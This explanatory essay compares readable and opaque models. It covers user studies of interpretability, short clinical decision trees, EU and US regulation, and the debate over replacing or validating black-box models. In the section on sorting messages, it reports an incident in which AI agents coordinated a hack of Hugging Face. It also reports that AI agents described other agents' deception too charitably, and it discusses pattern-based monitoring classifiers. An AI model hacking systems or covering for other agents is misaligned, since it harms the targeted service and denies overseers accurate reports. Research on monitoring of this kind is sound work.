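Accuracy tests usually score a model alone, but in most high-stakes decisions a person sees the prediction and then decides. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how a model's readability affects the people using it, in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions.

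People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict. But they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing some large errors. For an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. The researchers suggest that seeing the weights overloaded people with information.

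This is strong evidence against assuming that a readable model makes its users more careful, but weaker evidence about specialists who inspect a model before anyone uses it. The participants were not property experts and judged one prediction at a time. In the pneumonia and head-injury projects, doctors had time to read and discuss the whole model, and they noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk in one and that "brain bleed" was an input in the other. Reading a model once, during its development, can be worthwhile even if showing its weights to a busy doctor for every patient does not help.

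Two experiments with clinicians also found limited benefits from explanations. In one, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with an explanation that highlighted areas of the chest X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

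In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding similar example images reduced it to 14.3, but the further improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with the examples. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both experiments used image models, so neither shows how clinicians would perform using a short rule.

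Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, warned that researchers often assume a type of model is interpretable and then concentrate on making it more accurate. They distinguished tests with experts doing real work, tests with people doing simplified tasks, and measurements that involve no people, such as the size of a decision tree. Research on transparent models still relies heavily on the last kind, which cannot show whether a doctor makes better decisions with a short tree.

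A short model might help simply because staff may use it. Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues write in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* (2026) that hospitals rarely use existing tools for predicting delirium after surgery, partly because the tools need too much data and calculation. They fitted very short trees to the records of 61,150 surgical patients in Berlin, 9% of whom had signs of delirium in the recovery room. One tree uses age, general physical condition and whether the surgery involves the bones, joints or muscles. It needs an average of 1.5 of these facts per patient.

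The tree is easy to use but not very accurate, with a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 85%. Among 10,000 patients, 900 of them with delirium, it would identify 288 cases and wrongly flag about 1,365 other patients. Wegwarth and colleagues report that their tree-building methods beat random forests and logistic regression, with an average of sensitivity and specificity of about 60% against 52% or less. That comparison is unfair because the other methods caught at most 4% of cases, apparently because nobody had lowered their cutoffs to suit a rare condition.

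The study also shows that a simple rule can fail in a new setting. An earlier tree for the same purpose, built from carefully collected research data, was simple enough for staff to memorise, but it scored 49% on the Berlin records, where guessing gives 50%. With new cutoffs it reached 54%. The study used past records, so it can't show whether doctors would use the new trees or whether fewer patients would develop delirium.

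### What the law requires

The main European and American rules don't require a model whose whole calculation a person can follow, though some make such a model easier to use.

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and helping police estimate the risk of reoffending. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also provide for human oversight, keep technical records and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. People affected by some of these decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

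The EU's transparency requirements are demanding, and Billa and colleagues call them stringent, but an opaque model can meet them with good documentation, testing and supervision. A rule written entirely by people falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, while one that a program learned from data may fall inside it, even if both are short enough to fit on a card. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses like those above, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

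American lending law favours transparent models more directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The official commentary accepts several ways to choose them, such as naming the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average.

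With an additive model, a lender can find the main reasons for a rejection by subtraction. Suppose an average applicant gets 0.2 points for level of debt, 0.5 for payment history and 0.1 for length of credit history, and a rejected applicant gets −0.6, 0.4 and −0.1. The shortfalls are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, so the lender would name debt first and length of credit history second. With an opaque model, the lender needs a post-hoc method to divide up the score and has to show that the resulting reasons are accurate. The law permits this, but the extra step can go wrong.

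The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians doesn't count as one if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends describing the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing in plain language. A program that applies six bedside criteria can meet the review condition more easily than a neural network can.

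The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however transparent the software is. A readable model that detects bleeding on a CT scan therefore needs the same kind of regulatory review as an opaque one. Being readable also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a decision tree that performs no better than guessing could satisfy the condition about independent review.

### Sorting messages with patterns or with language models

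Some AI safety work involves a similar choice between a readable classifier and an opaque one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days. Kumar and colleagues note that the investigators worked with AI agents to develop simple text patterns for classifying messages, although these agents could have classified the messages themselves. The investigators had found that AI agents tended to be "overly charitable" when describing other agents' reasoning and deception.

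Kumar and colleagues present this bias as a reason to prefer the patterns, which is sensible because a reviewer can read a pattern, count its mistakes on a sample of messages, and know that it will always treat identical wording the same way. But a pattern misses messages that express the same idea in other words, and an AI agent that helps write the patterns may pass on its own blind spots, so investigators still need to read some of the messages that no pattern matched. CLIPPER, which has a language model write rules from labelled examples, could automate part of the work, but it depends on people labelling those examples correctly.

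Text patterns are also fast and almost free to run, but this advantage has become less important. At current language model prices, few investigators would choose a pattern just to save money. Typed decision models, a new kind of language model, return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers without generating text. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) compared four of them with three ordinary language models. Two commercial decision models took about 0.1 seconds per table row, while GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary language model, took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds per decision. For detecting unusual rows, a million decisions cost $16 with Jev, the first of the decision models, and $68 with GPT-6 Luna.

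Consistency is still a strong argument for written rules. A rule about blood pressure gives the same answer wherever the blood-pressure column is in a table. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each request to a model without changing its content, for example by listing a table's columns in a different order. For every model, at least a third of the decisions about individual rows changed under at least one rewrite. Changing the column order alone altered 15 to 23% of these decisions.

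Overall accuracy changed much less, because most of the altered decisions were borderline and were wrong about as often as they were right. Such changes may be acceptable when estimating how many messages in a large collection are suspicious, but they are harder to defend when the decision concerns one person, whose result could depend on how a programmer arranged the table. The probabilities help to identify the decisions most likely to change. Among the quarter of row decisions in which Jev was most confident, rewriting the table changed only 0.9%, so an organisation could send the less certain ones to a person.

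Decision models are also a poor choice when enough labelled data are available. Models trained on about 64 or more labelled rows matched or beat all the language models at classifying rows. With the full training data, the best conventional method, a form of boosted trees, scored 80.0 out of 100 on a measure that weights every class equally, while the best language model scored 62.5 without labelled examples.

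### Replace the model or validate its results

Those who favour replacement argue that an organisation should never use an opaque model where a transparent one is equally accurate, because the opaque model then has risks but no added benefit. Reading the transparent model is also an easy second check that can find a fault in the data, like the one about asthma, before it harms anyone. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and others, adds that simple, accurate models exist for many real datasets. An organisation therefore can't claim to need a black box until it has looked for a transparent model.

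Opponents have long objected that this rules out too much. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) called restricting machine learning to interpretable models "often a severe limitation" and proposed explaining opaque models instead. But post-hoc explanations can be wrong, so the stronger alternative is to judge a medical model by patient outcomes. The philosopher Alex John London argued along these lines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed they helped.

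On this view, a hospital should test the model on new patients, ideally in a trial that compares care with and without it, and keep monitoring the results. Such a trial can reveal faults that nobody would notice by reading the model, including a rule that looks sensible but doesn't work. It also measures how well doctors perform when using the model, which matters because people don't reliably use readable models well. If an opaque model prevents more deaths in a fair trial, refusing to use it because it is opaque would mean that more patients die.

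The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first applies only where accuracy is equal and the second is strongest where the opaque model is clearly better. A transparent model still needs a trial or other prospective test. The case for using the PECARN head and abdominal rules rests on tests on thousands of new children, as well as on the rules' brevity.

The disagreement is about what to do before good evidence on outcomes exists. A trial of the pneumonia model could have exposed the asthma fault, but only by sending some asthmatics home without intensive care. A doctor could find the same fault by looking at one curve. A hospital may also need years of monitoring data to notice that a model's rare errors, such as missed brain injuries, have become more common, while a doctor who can read the model may see at once that a change in treatment or record-keeping has made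 one of its inputs unreliable.
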